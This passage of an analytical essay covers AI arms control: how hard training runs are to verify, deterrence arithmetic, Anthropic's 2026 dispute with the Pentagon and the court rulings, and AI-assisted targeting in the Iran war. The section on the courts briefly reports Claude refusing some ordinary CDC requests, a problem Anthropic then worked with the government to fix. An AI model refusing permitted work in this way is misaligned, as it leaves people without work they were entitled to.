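Improvements in monitoring can also make spying easier. AI that searches a company's records for a forbidden training run can also combine those records with satellite images and data on hiring and electricity use to work out the company's plans. A state that hands over data today also has to consider what an enemy's future AI might extract from it.

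No measurement can determine how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers were judgements about how much doubt to accept, not scientific findings. The treaty the two countries signed that year didn't cover underground tests, and opponents of a complete ban could always point to some way of hiding a test.

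Daley thinks these problems make each other worse. A state that fears spying releases less data, which makes its rival more doubtful. Critics in the rival country then demand more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. The missile treaty of 1987 shows that this sequence, though plausible, isn't inevitable. Under that treaty, a better sensor gave both sides more assurance because its designers had limited what it could reveal. Daley wants something similar for AI, with the inspected state able to check what monitors collected and kept. He also wants independent experts to test in advance what each method can detect and what it leaks.

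### Cheaper training and smaller sites

Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, as they assume, the clusters that monitors have to find shrink at the same rate. The table starts with a model that needs 100,000 chips and assumes that training time stays the same.

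| Years later | Chips needed | How hard the site is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | Easy |
| 2 | 11,000 | Probably easy |
| 4 | 1,200 | Unclear |
| 6 | 140 | Probably difficult |
| 8 | 15 | Too small for the draft's register |

More efficient chips would shorten these periods because they need less space and electricity for the same work. The smaller gains that Gundlach and colleagues found for small models would lengthen them. A developer might also divide one run among several companies or countries. Each site could then appear harmless, and monitors would have to work out that the sites were all part of the same run.

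Without the MIRI draft's restrictions on research, chip tracking would therefore buy several years at most.

### When imperfect detection is enough

Monitoring can deter cheating without catching every violation, as long as a potential cheater thinks it will probably fail or lose more than it gains. In Coe and Vaynman's model, some level of imperfect monitoring is always enough for a deal if inspections reveal nothing of military value.

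Suppose that a secret project takes T months to bring any advantage, and that other states have a chance q of discovering it each month. The chance that it stays hidden until it succeeds is (1 − q)^T. If success is worth G and discovery costs L, cheating doesn't pay when

(1 − q)^T ≤ L / (G + L)

With G = 4 and L = 2, the project's chance of staying hidden must be at most one in three. The table shows this chance for three hypothetical projects.

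| Time before the project brings an advantage | Hidden if q = 5% | Hidden if q = 10% | Hidden if q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 12 months | 54% | 28% | 7% |
| 24 months | 29% | 8% | 0.5% |

Monitors with a 10% chance of detecting a project each month can deter one that takes a year. They can't deter a software change that takes a month, because that would require at least a 67% chance of detecting it in that month. This is another reason to limit things that take a long time to build, such as large drone fleets and data centres.

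A more valuable prize requires better monitoring. If G were 100 instead of 4, deterring the one-year project would take a 28% chance of discovery each month. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting control over its rivals might put G far above 100.

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would be so dangerous to its owner that winning the race to build it is worth little. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the rival does the same is more than one in nine, so fairly weak monitoring could give each state enough confidence to hold back. But a government that thought it could control superintelligence, and valued racing alone at 12, would race even if it were certain that its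 rival was holding back. Monitoring could then deter it only if being caught would lead to a response that made racing less attractive.

Other states also have to discover a violation early enough to respond. Daley notes that finding a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model is "information, not a warning". He wants monitoring during the run, a fast way to demand an inspection, and penalties agreed in advance, such as a loss of market access. A government could also expel the inspectors and start training openly in a data centre it had already declared. Everyone would know at once, but the chips would already be in place, and other states might have only a few months to stop the run.

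## Companies that refuse to supply military uses

Governments buy their most advanced AI models from a handful of companies, and any of those companies can refuse to sell for a particular use. The buyer then has to go without unless another company makes a model that is as good. Even then, switching takes time and money, because the buyer has to test the new model and rebuild the software that relied on the old one. A refusal can also set a standard if other companies copy it or lawmakers write it into law.

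How much a refusal achieves depends on how long the buyer would take to get an equivalent elsewhere, and on what terms. Suppose that the risk from some use is spread evenly over H months, that the buyer needs T months to find a replacement, and that the use is then r times as risky as it would have been with the refused product. The refusal prevents this fraction of the risk:

1 − r(1 − T/H)

The figures below are invented and cover five years (H = 60).

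| Delay (T) | Risk with the replacement (r) | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | The same (1) | None |
| 6 months | The same (1) | 10% lower |
| 24 months | The same (1) | 40% lower |
| 6 months | Half, because the new supplier also insists on limits (0.5) | 55% lower |
| 6 months | A fifth higher, because the new model is less reliable (1.2) | 8% higher |

A short delay therefore matters much less than what the next supplier will agree to.

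### Google, OpenAI and the robot makers

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees objected, and in June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then published *AI at Google* (2018), a set of principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. Google still offered to help the armed forces with other work, such as cybersecurity and training.

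The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Palantir, a data-analysis company keen to do military work, took over much of it and in 2024 won a contract worth up to $480 million for the system Maven had become. Google's refusal probably delayed the programme by months at most. It didn't set a standard for the industry either, since Microsoft announced a few months after Google's decision that it would keep selling to the military.

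Google removed its weapons pledge in February 2025. Two of its senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained in *Responsible AI* (2025) that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. For more than six years, other companies had done the work Google refused, which probably made the pledge harder to defend to shareholders.

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. Sam Biddle reported in The Intercept that the company had deleted those words, though it still told users not to develop weapons or harm people. In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work on defences against drones with Anduril, a weapons company, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI gave up little business by keeping the ban while the Pentagon had few uses for chatbots.

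Six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and the Chinese company Unitree, promised in October 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. But Ghost Robotics, which didn't sign, had exhibited a four-legged robot with a rifle on its back a year earlier, so the pledge wouldn't have delayed a buyer who wanted one. In 2024 Chinese troops displayed rifle-carrying robots that looked like Unitree's. Unitree has said it doesn't sell to the army, but a buyer can resell a robot to someone who then arms it.

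### What Anthropic refused

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, is a much harder test, because the Pentagon was already relying on Anthropic's model Claude when it demanded new terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic allowed them uses that it forbade to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. It kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. These were only contract terms. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the prohibitions.

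Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each prohibition. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but said that current models weren't reliable enough to control them and would endanger soldiers and civilians. Anthropic had offered to help make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

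The surveillance prohibition protects liberty and has little to do with catastrophic risk as defined here. The weapons prohibition is more relevant, but by Amodei's reasoning it would end once the models were reliable enough and had proper oversight. It also doesn't cover decision-support systems, and Amodei wrote proudly that Claude was helping with intelligence analysis and operational planning. It wouldn't have stopped the drones that already choose their own targets in Ukraine, because they use small image-recognition programs, not models like Claude.

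### The ultimatum and the other companies' agreements

In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or force it to supply Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

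After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, allowing six months for departments that relied on them. Hegseth went further and announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal letter in March was narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that Anthropic read it as applying only to customers' use of Claude in their Pentagon contracts. He also offered to supply the models at nominal cost until the Pentagon had replaced them.

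Hegseth had told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms a few days before the deadline. Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force.

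OpenAI's published clause on weapons is a weak restriction. It allows all lawful purposes, and it stops the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. The Pentagon writes that policy itself, and its directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, doesn't prohibit any class of them. In a leaked memo to staff, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone, and he was talking about a competitor, but he seems to have been right about this clause. OpenAI also said it would keep control of its own safety software, which could restrain the Pentagon more than the clause does if OpenAI were willing to use it against such a customer.

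### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to two of three judges |
| Ruling | District court in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Court of Appeals for the DC Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
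| Result | Illegal, and permanently blocked | Legal, and still in force |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. The government had argued that Anthropic might sabotage Claude during a war. But Anthropic couldn't alter a model or switch it off once the Pentagon had it, and the government dropped much of this argument. Lin also noted that Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case for the designation, emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed it, to say that they were "very close" to a deal. This suggests that Michael did not see Anthropic as a likely saboteur.

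The D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to criticism. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as accepting that Anthropic had "noble intentions". But the 2018 law covers technology whose function somebody may manipulate, and Katsas reasoned that a company manipulates its model's function when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

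Steptoe also explains the Pentagon's more practical worry, that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The evidence for this was thin. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The worry still had some basis, because a commander can't wait for a supplier to fix a refusal during a battle.

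Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to buy a product with conditions, and Lin said it could choose another vendor. Her ruling protects a company that criticises the government. The Washington ruling allows the Pentagon to treat the refusal itself as a security risk and to make its contractors remove the product from their work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. The Washington court's reasoning also discourages effective safeguards, because a company gives the Pentagon better grounds to exclude it by training its model to refuse a use than by relying on a promise in a contract.

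On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because, since 2018, it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The court does not appear to have decided yet. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, while other agencies may use it.

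### Who should set the limits

The government's main argument was about democracy. MeriTalk quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that military authority belongs to the president and his department, "not a tech company". Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. If armed forces come to depend on one company's model, that company could decide questions of defence policy through its terms of service, though nobody elected it. Another company's scruples might also be much worse than Anthropic's.

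Michael complained more specifically that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the prohibitions. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but it would require an officer to ask a supplier for permission during an attack. A fixed rule that the Pentagon knew in advance would interfere less with command.

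Anthropic replied that it had never claimed a role in operational decisions and would help the Pentagon move to another provider. Companies often decline to sell things, and a refusal is not a veto if the customer can buy elsewhere. That defence is convincing only while a replacement exists. The government has most reason to call a refusal undemocratic when the refusal actually prevents it from doing something, so the defence is weakest for the refusals that restrict military use most.

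Michael was still making the case on television on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms forbade weapons development and battlefield management. RedState reports that Anthropic had permitted weapons development, and Lin also says the dispute came down to only two prohibitions. If Michael was describing the terms Anthropic had offered the Pentagon, he was probably wrong.

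### How hard Claude was to replace

The government's timetable gives a rough idea of how long replacing Claude would take. Trump allowed six months. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives 30 September as the Pentagon's deadline for ending all its work with Anthropic, seven months after Trump's order. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed. By November, Michael said the Pentagon no longer used it for "war activities".

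The Pentagon needed those seven months to replace Claude in work that Anthropic was willing to do. For the two uses Anthropic refused, the delay may have been close to zero, because companies with comparable models had already accepted broader terms. Even a full seven-month delay, followed by an equally risky replacement, would have prevented only about 12% of the risk over five years. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had also said in February that it had no interest in either use. If that was true, the refusal prevented nothing at the time, though it might have mattered under a later secretary who wanted either one.

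The dispute may have done more to set a standard. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and Altman evidently felt he had to claim similar limits for OpenAI's agreement. But other suppliers also saw what refusing could cost. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it, and the company told the court it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Anthropic survived comfortably, and investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when it went public, but a small firm that depends on defence contracts could not take the same risk.

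### Why voluntary limits can disappear

In the same week that it defied Hegseth, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Keeping the military prohibitions was the smaller commercial risk. It endangered one customer's business, and perhaps that of its contractors, while a pause would have held up Anthropic's main product as its rivals continued. No outsider had the right to enforce either commitment.

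On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, four days after Anthropic lost in the appeals court. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'Robust Internal Control'*), but nobody can enforce it in court, and a company that left would mainly risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. An auditor might at least make it harder for a company to abandon a limit quietly, but none of the three measures restricts what a company may sell to an army.

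### What would make a refusal last

A better contract would help a little. Anthropic could not tell whether the Pentagon was keeping to its terms. A contract could require the military to record how it used the model, and let an official with security clearance, such as the department's inspector general, check those records. It could also set a long notice period for changing the terms, so that a supplier would have more than three days to decide. But the US government can normally end a contract whenever it likes, which also ends the restrictions.

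Congress could do much more. The Pentagon insists that suppliers allow every lawful use, so a law against a particular use would remove it from all their contracts at once. For example, Congress could write into law the requirement for human judgement that is now policy under Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon would then gain nothing by changing suppliers, and elected representatives would have set the limit, which answers the objection about democracy. Congress could also amend the 2018 law so that a restriction stated openly in a supplier's contract does not count as a supply chain risk. The Pentagon could still buy from another supplier, but it could no longer make its contractors drop the product because of the restriction.

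Companies could also commit jointly to refusing a use. If five companies have suitable models and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing, the chance that all five refuse is only about 33%. If each agreed to refuse as long as the others did, there would be much less pressure to give in. However, competitors who agree not to supply a customer may be breaking antitrust law, so they would probably need an exemption from Congress. Even a unanimous refusal would have limited effect, because an army can run an open-weight model on its own computers without the developer's cooperation.

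## Indirect effects on risk outside the restricted category

A restriction can change risks that it doesn't cover, even if every army and supplier obeys it. It may push armies towards something just as dangerous, which is displacement (d in the earlier formula). It may also make the next agreement easier or harder to reach, which is one of the other indirect effects (x).

### Practice for governing general AI

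Besides his arguments about mass killing and escalation, Aguirre claimed in his essay for the Future of Life Institute that a treaty on autonomous weapons would be practice for governing general AI, meaning systems that can do most intellectual work. He thought the two technologies pose many of the same difficulties. Rivals who fear coming second may neglect safety, and they keep secrets from one another. Early versions of both technologies are dangerous because they are unreliable, and the danger continues in later versions because they are so capable. People may be unable to predict or control either one. Armed forces are certain to be involved with autonomous weapons and may be involved with general AI.

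Bodies such as the OECD usually leave military questions out of their work on AI because that makes agreement easier. Aguirre objected that they therefore get no practice with the disputes over national power that would dominate the worst kind of AI race. He thought an agreement among military powers would be easiest to reach on autonomous weapons, because the public and most AI researchers disliked these weapons and few interest groups promoted them.

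His critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that this would change as the weapons became more useful in battle. The critic has been right so far, since Russia and Ukraine have both begun testing such weapons in war and Russia has obstructed the talks.

The critic also doubted that anyone had learned much from the landmine treaty that would help with general AI, even though some mines are technically autonomous weapons. Aguirre answered that the Biological Weapons Convention was a better comparison and that people had learned something from it about governing dangerous technology. That comparison is not very encouraging, because the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while it was a party to the convention.

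The critic suggested that states might find it easier to agree on civilian AI or supercomputing. Aguirre replied that an easy agreement may not be worth much, because the point is to show that states can agree on something their armed forces care about. That is a good answer, but states are less likely to reach an agreement of that kind.

The critic's last objection was that governments need to learn how to develop AI safely, not just how to forbid it, and that a ban would prevent the practice it was meant to provide. Aguirre pointed out that armies could still practise on non-lethal and defensive systems.

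One of the essay's more hostile readers thought that companies might well build general AI for science or profit, in which case a treaty about warfare would be the wrong tool. Aguirre accepted that his precedent would then matter less, but wanted to prepare for several possibilities. Companies lead the field today, though governments have become much more involved with them.

Another reader thought that most regulation does more harm than good and is hard to repeal. On this view, campaigners who push for a bad rule on weapons will lose the trust they need for a rule on general AI. Aguirre replied that armies will have some policy on these weapons anyway, so the choice is which one. He also doubted that goodwill towards agreements runs out, though he admitted he could be wrong. Neither side had evidence about how much harm a bad weapons treaty would do. States can at least leave a treaty,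 as five members of the landmine ban recently did.

Even a small effect on the chance of later agreements could matter as much as a treaty's direct effect on risk. Suppose that general AI accounts for 40% of catastrophic risk and that a good treaty on it would remove half of that. Each percentage point that a weapons treaty adds to the chance of a general AI treaty then reduces total risk by 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.2%. If the weapons treaty directly reduced total risk by 1%, raising that chance by five points would double its benefit, and lowering it by five points would cancel the benefit.

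### Whether one agreement leads to another

Scharre and Lamberth think successful arms control tends to build on earlier agreements about similar technologies. The modern bans on chemical and biological weapons followed ancient prohibitions on poison, and the 1997 landmine ban probably made the 2008 ban on cluster munitions possible. They also suspect that early nuclear treaties during the Cold War made later ones more likely.

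The nuclear treaties are weak evidence that one restriction leads to another, because better relations between Washington and Moscow could have produced each of them separately. The treaty banning cluster munitions is stronger evidence. Many of the same non-profits had campaigned for the earlier landmine treaty, and members of both treaties promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon. But the cluster munitions treaty attracted fewer states, with 123 members by 2022 compared with 164 for the landmine treaty.

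Agreements can also break down one after another. The United States announced in 2001 that it would leave the treaty limiting missile defences. It later planned missile-defence sites in Eastern Europe, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, probably in response.

A weak negotiation can lead dissatisfied states to seek stronger rules elsewhere. When CCW members discussed landmines in 1995, only 14 states supported a ban, and the rules they adopted the next year still allowed anti-personnel mines. The minority then started its own process. Seventy-five states met in Ottawa in October 1996, and the ban followed in 1997. InfoCom reports that some observers and former officers now want states to prepare a similar route for autonomous weapons, after the CCW's inconclusive result in November.

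However, a treaty without the main military powers would not provide the practice Aguirre wanted. Diplomats would learn how to proceed without the United States, Russia and China, which would help little with general AI if American and Chinese companies are building it. A treaty that the powers joined because it required nothing of them could be worse, since they might expect the same terms next time.

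A real agreement among military powers on autonomous weapons would probably lower total risk a little by making later agreements easier. The evidence for this is weak, because the known examples of one agreement making another easier involve similar weapons or the same two rivals. None shows that a weapons treaty helps states control a general-purpose technology.

### From battleships to cruisers

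The evidence for displacement is better. In 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to prevent an expensive arms race. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) describes how the treaty fixed the ratio of their total tonnage in battleships, battlecruisers and aircraft carriers. The treaty also limited battleships to 35,000 tons each and stopped the construction of new ones for ten years.

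The powers that signed the Washington Naval Treaty did not limit how many cruisers, destroyers and submarines they could build. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* explains that these ships only had to stay within 10,000 tons. Navies therefore began building cruisers up to that limit, and a race in cruisers replaced the race in battleships. *Treaty Cruiser*, a history of these cruisers, describes the limit as both a maximum and a minimum for new designs, because no navy wanted a cruiser smaller than its rivals were allowed to build.

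The five powers failed to close the gap at Geneva in 1927 but succeeded in London in 1930. Arms Control Wonk (2012) presents the London treaty as an extension of the Washington one, so the same history gives some support to the precedent argument. Japan resented its smaller share and refused to renew either treaty, according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*, and unrestricted building resumed.

The cruiser race did not cancel the whole benefit. A battleship could be three and a half times as heavy as a treaty cruiser, and the powers kept some limits on their navies for 14 years. In the formula, d was probably well above zero but below one.

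The Washington treaty may also have made war between the United States and Japan less likely while shifting some of the danger to Japan's neighbours. Arms Control Wonk quotes the historian Arthur Tiedemann, who thought the treaty protected the American and Japanese homelands from each other. But the United States had also promised not to fortify its western Pacific bases, and he concluded that this left Japan in "unchallengeable control" of East Asian waters.

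### Approving a machine's recommendation

A ban on autonomous weapons has a gap that is easy to see in advance. An army might have a drone that finds a vehicle, decides to attack it and strikes. It could comply with the ban by having the drone first send a picture to an operator, who presses "approve". If the operator has only five seconds to look, the drone is no longer in the restricted category but behaves almost exactly as before. Aguirre's essay explicitly set aside AI that identifies targets for people, so his proposal wouldn't have covered this drone.

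The United States has used decision-support systems on a large scale in its war with Iran. Maven, the Pentagon programme that Google left and Palantir took on, now combines satellite images and other intelligence to suggest targets. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* reports that it also ranks targets, recommends weapons and assesses the legal grounds for a strike. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

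A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but we can't infer from this how long anyone spent on each, because many officers could have worked at once and may have checked some targets before the war. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* describes a goal of identifying 1,000 objects as friend or foe within an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, though several people could share that work too. No public record appears to show the actual review times, but Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the time for review is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow.

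Armies have a strong reason to keep reviews short. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, believes that cutting the time between detecting and destroying a target from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control.

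On the first day of the war, a missile hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the details come from officials who spoke to reporters. The site had once been part of a military compound. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed but recorded the change in a tool that wasn't connected to the main target database. People reviewed the building several times without correcting the database.

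The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that investigators also found rushed targeting and heavy reliance on AI, but no public evidence shows that AI chose the school by itself. The outdated record could have led to the same attack without AI. In 1988, the crew of an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner without the involvement of AI, killing 290 people. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied to the attack on the school if people approved it, as the military says its rules require.

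Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI can speed up errors that come from unchallenged assumptions. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of proposed targets are wrong. If officers consider 50 a day and catch 60% of the errors, they approve one wrong target a day. If AI lets them consider 500 a day, but they catch only 10% of the errors, they approve more than 22. An army could therefore keep a person in every decision and still make far more mistakes.

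Requiring a person to approve each target would do little to prevent mass killing if the approvals were hurried. Aguirre's imagined attack on 100,000 people needed 200,000 drones. At five seconds per approval, 28 people could approve every drone's target in ten hours, while a minute per approval would require about 330 people. A minimum review time would therefore matter more than a requirement for human approval alone, although a government planning a massacre would presumably ignore both requirements.

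Requiring even brief human approval before an attack might help prevent accidental escalation. Two fleets that must wait for a person to approve can't exchange fire within a fraction of a second, and an officer might notice that something is wrong. A ban that moved militaries from autonomous weapons to decision-support systems could reduce the chance of an accidental war while barely protecting civilians from mistaken attacks.

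Displacement usually reduces a ban's benefit, but it would raise total risk only if the substitute were more dangerous than the original weapon. The naval treaty is good evidence that states build more of what a treaty leaves unrestricted. The Iran war is weaker evidence, because no ban pushed the Pentagon towards Maven, but it does show that the substitute already exists and that armies want it.

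### False assurance

After a strike like the one on Minab, a government could truthfully say it had obeyed a ban on autonomous weapons. People who believed the ban had kept humans in control of war might then see less need for rules on decision-support systems. Outsiders would have trouble correcting them because, as A News points out, public information often doesn't show how much a person was involved in a particular attack.

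The Washington treaty may have had a similar effect. The first serious history of the conference, published in 1940, concluded that the conference had prevented an arms race but encouraged illusions. This is a historian's judgement about public opinion, and it's hard to know whether governments would have prepared better for war without the treaty.

A narrow ban can also take attention from larger dangers. Aguirre's critic wanted campaigners to compare autonomous weapons with hypersonic missiles and AI-enabled cyber weapons before choosing a cause. Aguirre agreed that other technologies, including engineered biological weapons, deserved more attention, but he thought extra effort on autonomous weapons would be valuable because few organisations were working on them. Diplomats can work on several problems at once, but their capacity is limited. At the November conference, CCW members never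 reviewed how well states were carrying out the existing treaty. A News attributes this to procedural disagreements, so it doesn't show that work on autonomous weapons displaced the review.

Supporters of narrow bans expect them to draw attention to risks the bans don't cover. The landmine campaign began with six non-profits in 1992, and a year later 40 attended its conference. Much of that network later worked on cluster munitions. Even states that didn't join the treaty banning them, including the United States, changed their policies on the weapon. A campaign against autonomous weapons could similarly train people who later demand rules for decision-support systems.

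Restricting one category of AI could raise total risk by giving people false assurance, or lower it by strengthening the movement for further restrictions. The evidence for the second effect is somewhat better, because we can trace the people and organisations involved from one treaty to the next. But both treaties protected civilians from weapons that many states could do without, so they provide little evidence about whether the public would support restricting general AI.

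### What a ban could give up

Serious proposals to ban autonomous weapons would sacrifice few defences, because they would still allow systems such as a ship's missile defence. Aguirre also hoped that publicity about the danger would lead armies to invest in protection against the banned weapons. A ban that also covered defensive systems could leave ships and cities less safe, but there is no case yet that shows by how much.

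Giving up a defence can reduce catastrophic risk. Aguirre noted that very effective missile defences could weaken nuclear deterrence, because a country that thought it was safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972 partly for this reason.

Extending a ban to decision-support systems would close the gap but could give up more potential benefits. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope AI will prevent mistakes like Minab by comparing military records with public maps and flagging any mismatch for a person to check. That seems plausible, since such a check could have drawn attention to the school. But *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early American use of AI targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Lewis says armed forces rarely ask for features that protect civilians,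 so developers don't provide them. A rule requiring checks against public maps would preserve more of the potential benefits than a ban on all AI in targeting.

The remaining harm is to states that obey a restriction while others don't. Aguirre's critic feared that a campaign in democracies would turn their public against the weapons before any rival had agreed to give them up, leaving those democracies weaker and with less to bargain with. Aguirre replied that a state has to be willing to give something up before it can make an agreement, and that it should refuse to do something wrong even if others do it. His first point is sound, but a state can be willing to sign a treaty without disarming first.

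One-sided restraint would raise the risk of war if it tempted a rival to attack, and lower it if the abandoned weapon was likely to start a war by accident. Past treaties don't clearly show which effect is larger, but one contains a model for limiting the danger. When Britain, France and the United States renewed their naval limits in 1936 without Japan, they included an "escalator clause" that would raise the limits if Japan stayed out. A similar clause could let members resume building autonomous weapons if a rival deployed them.
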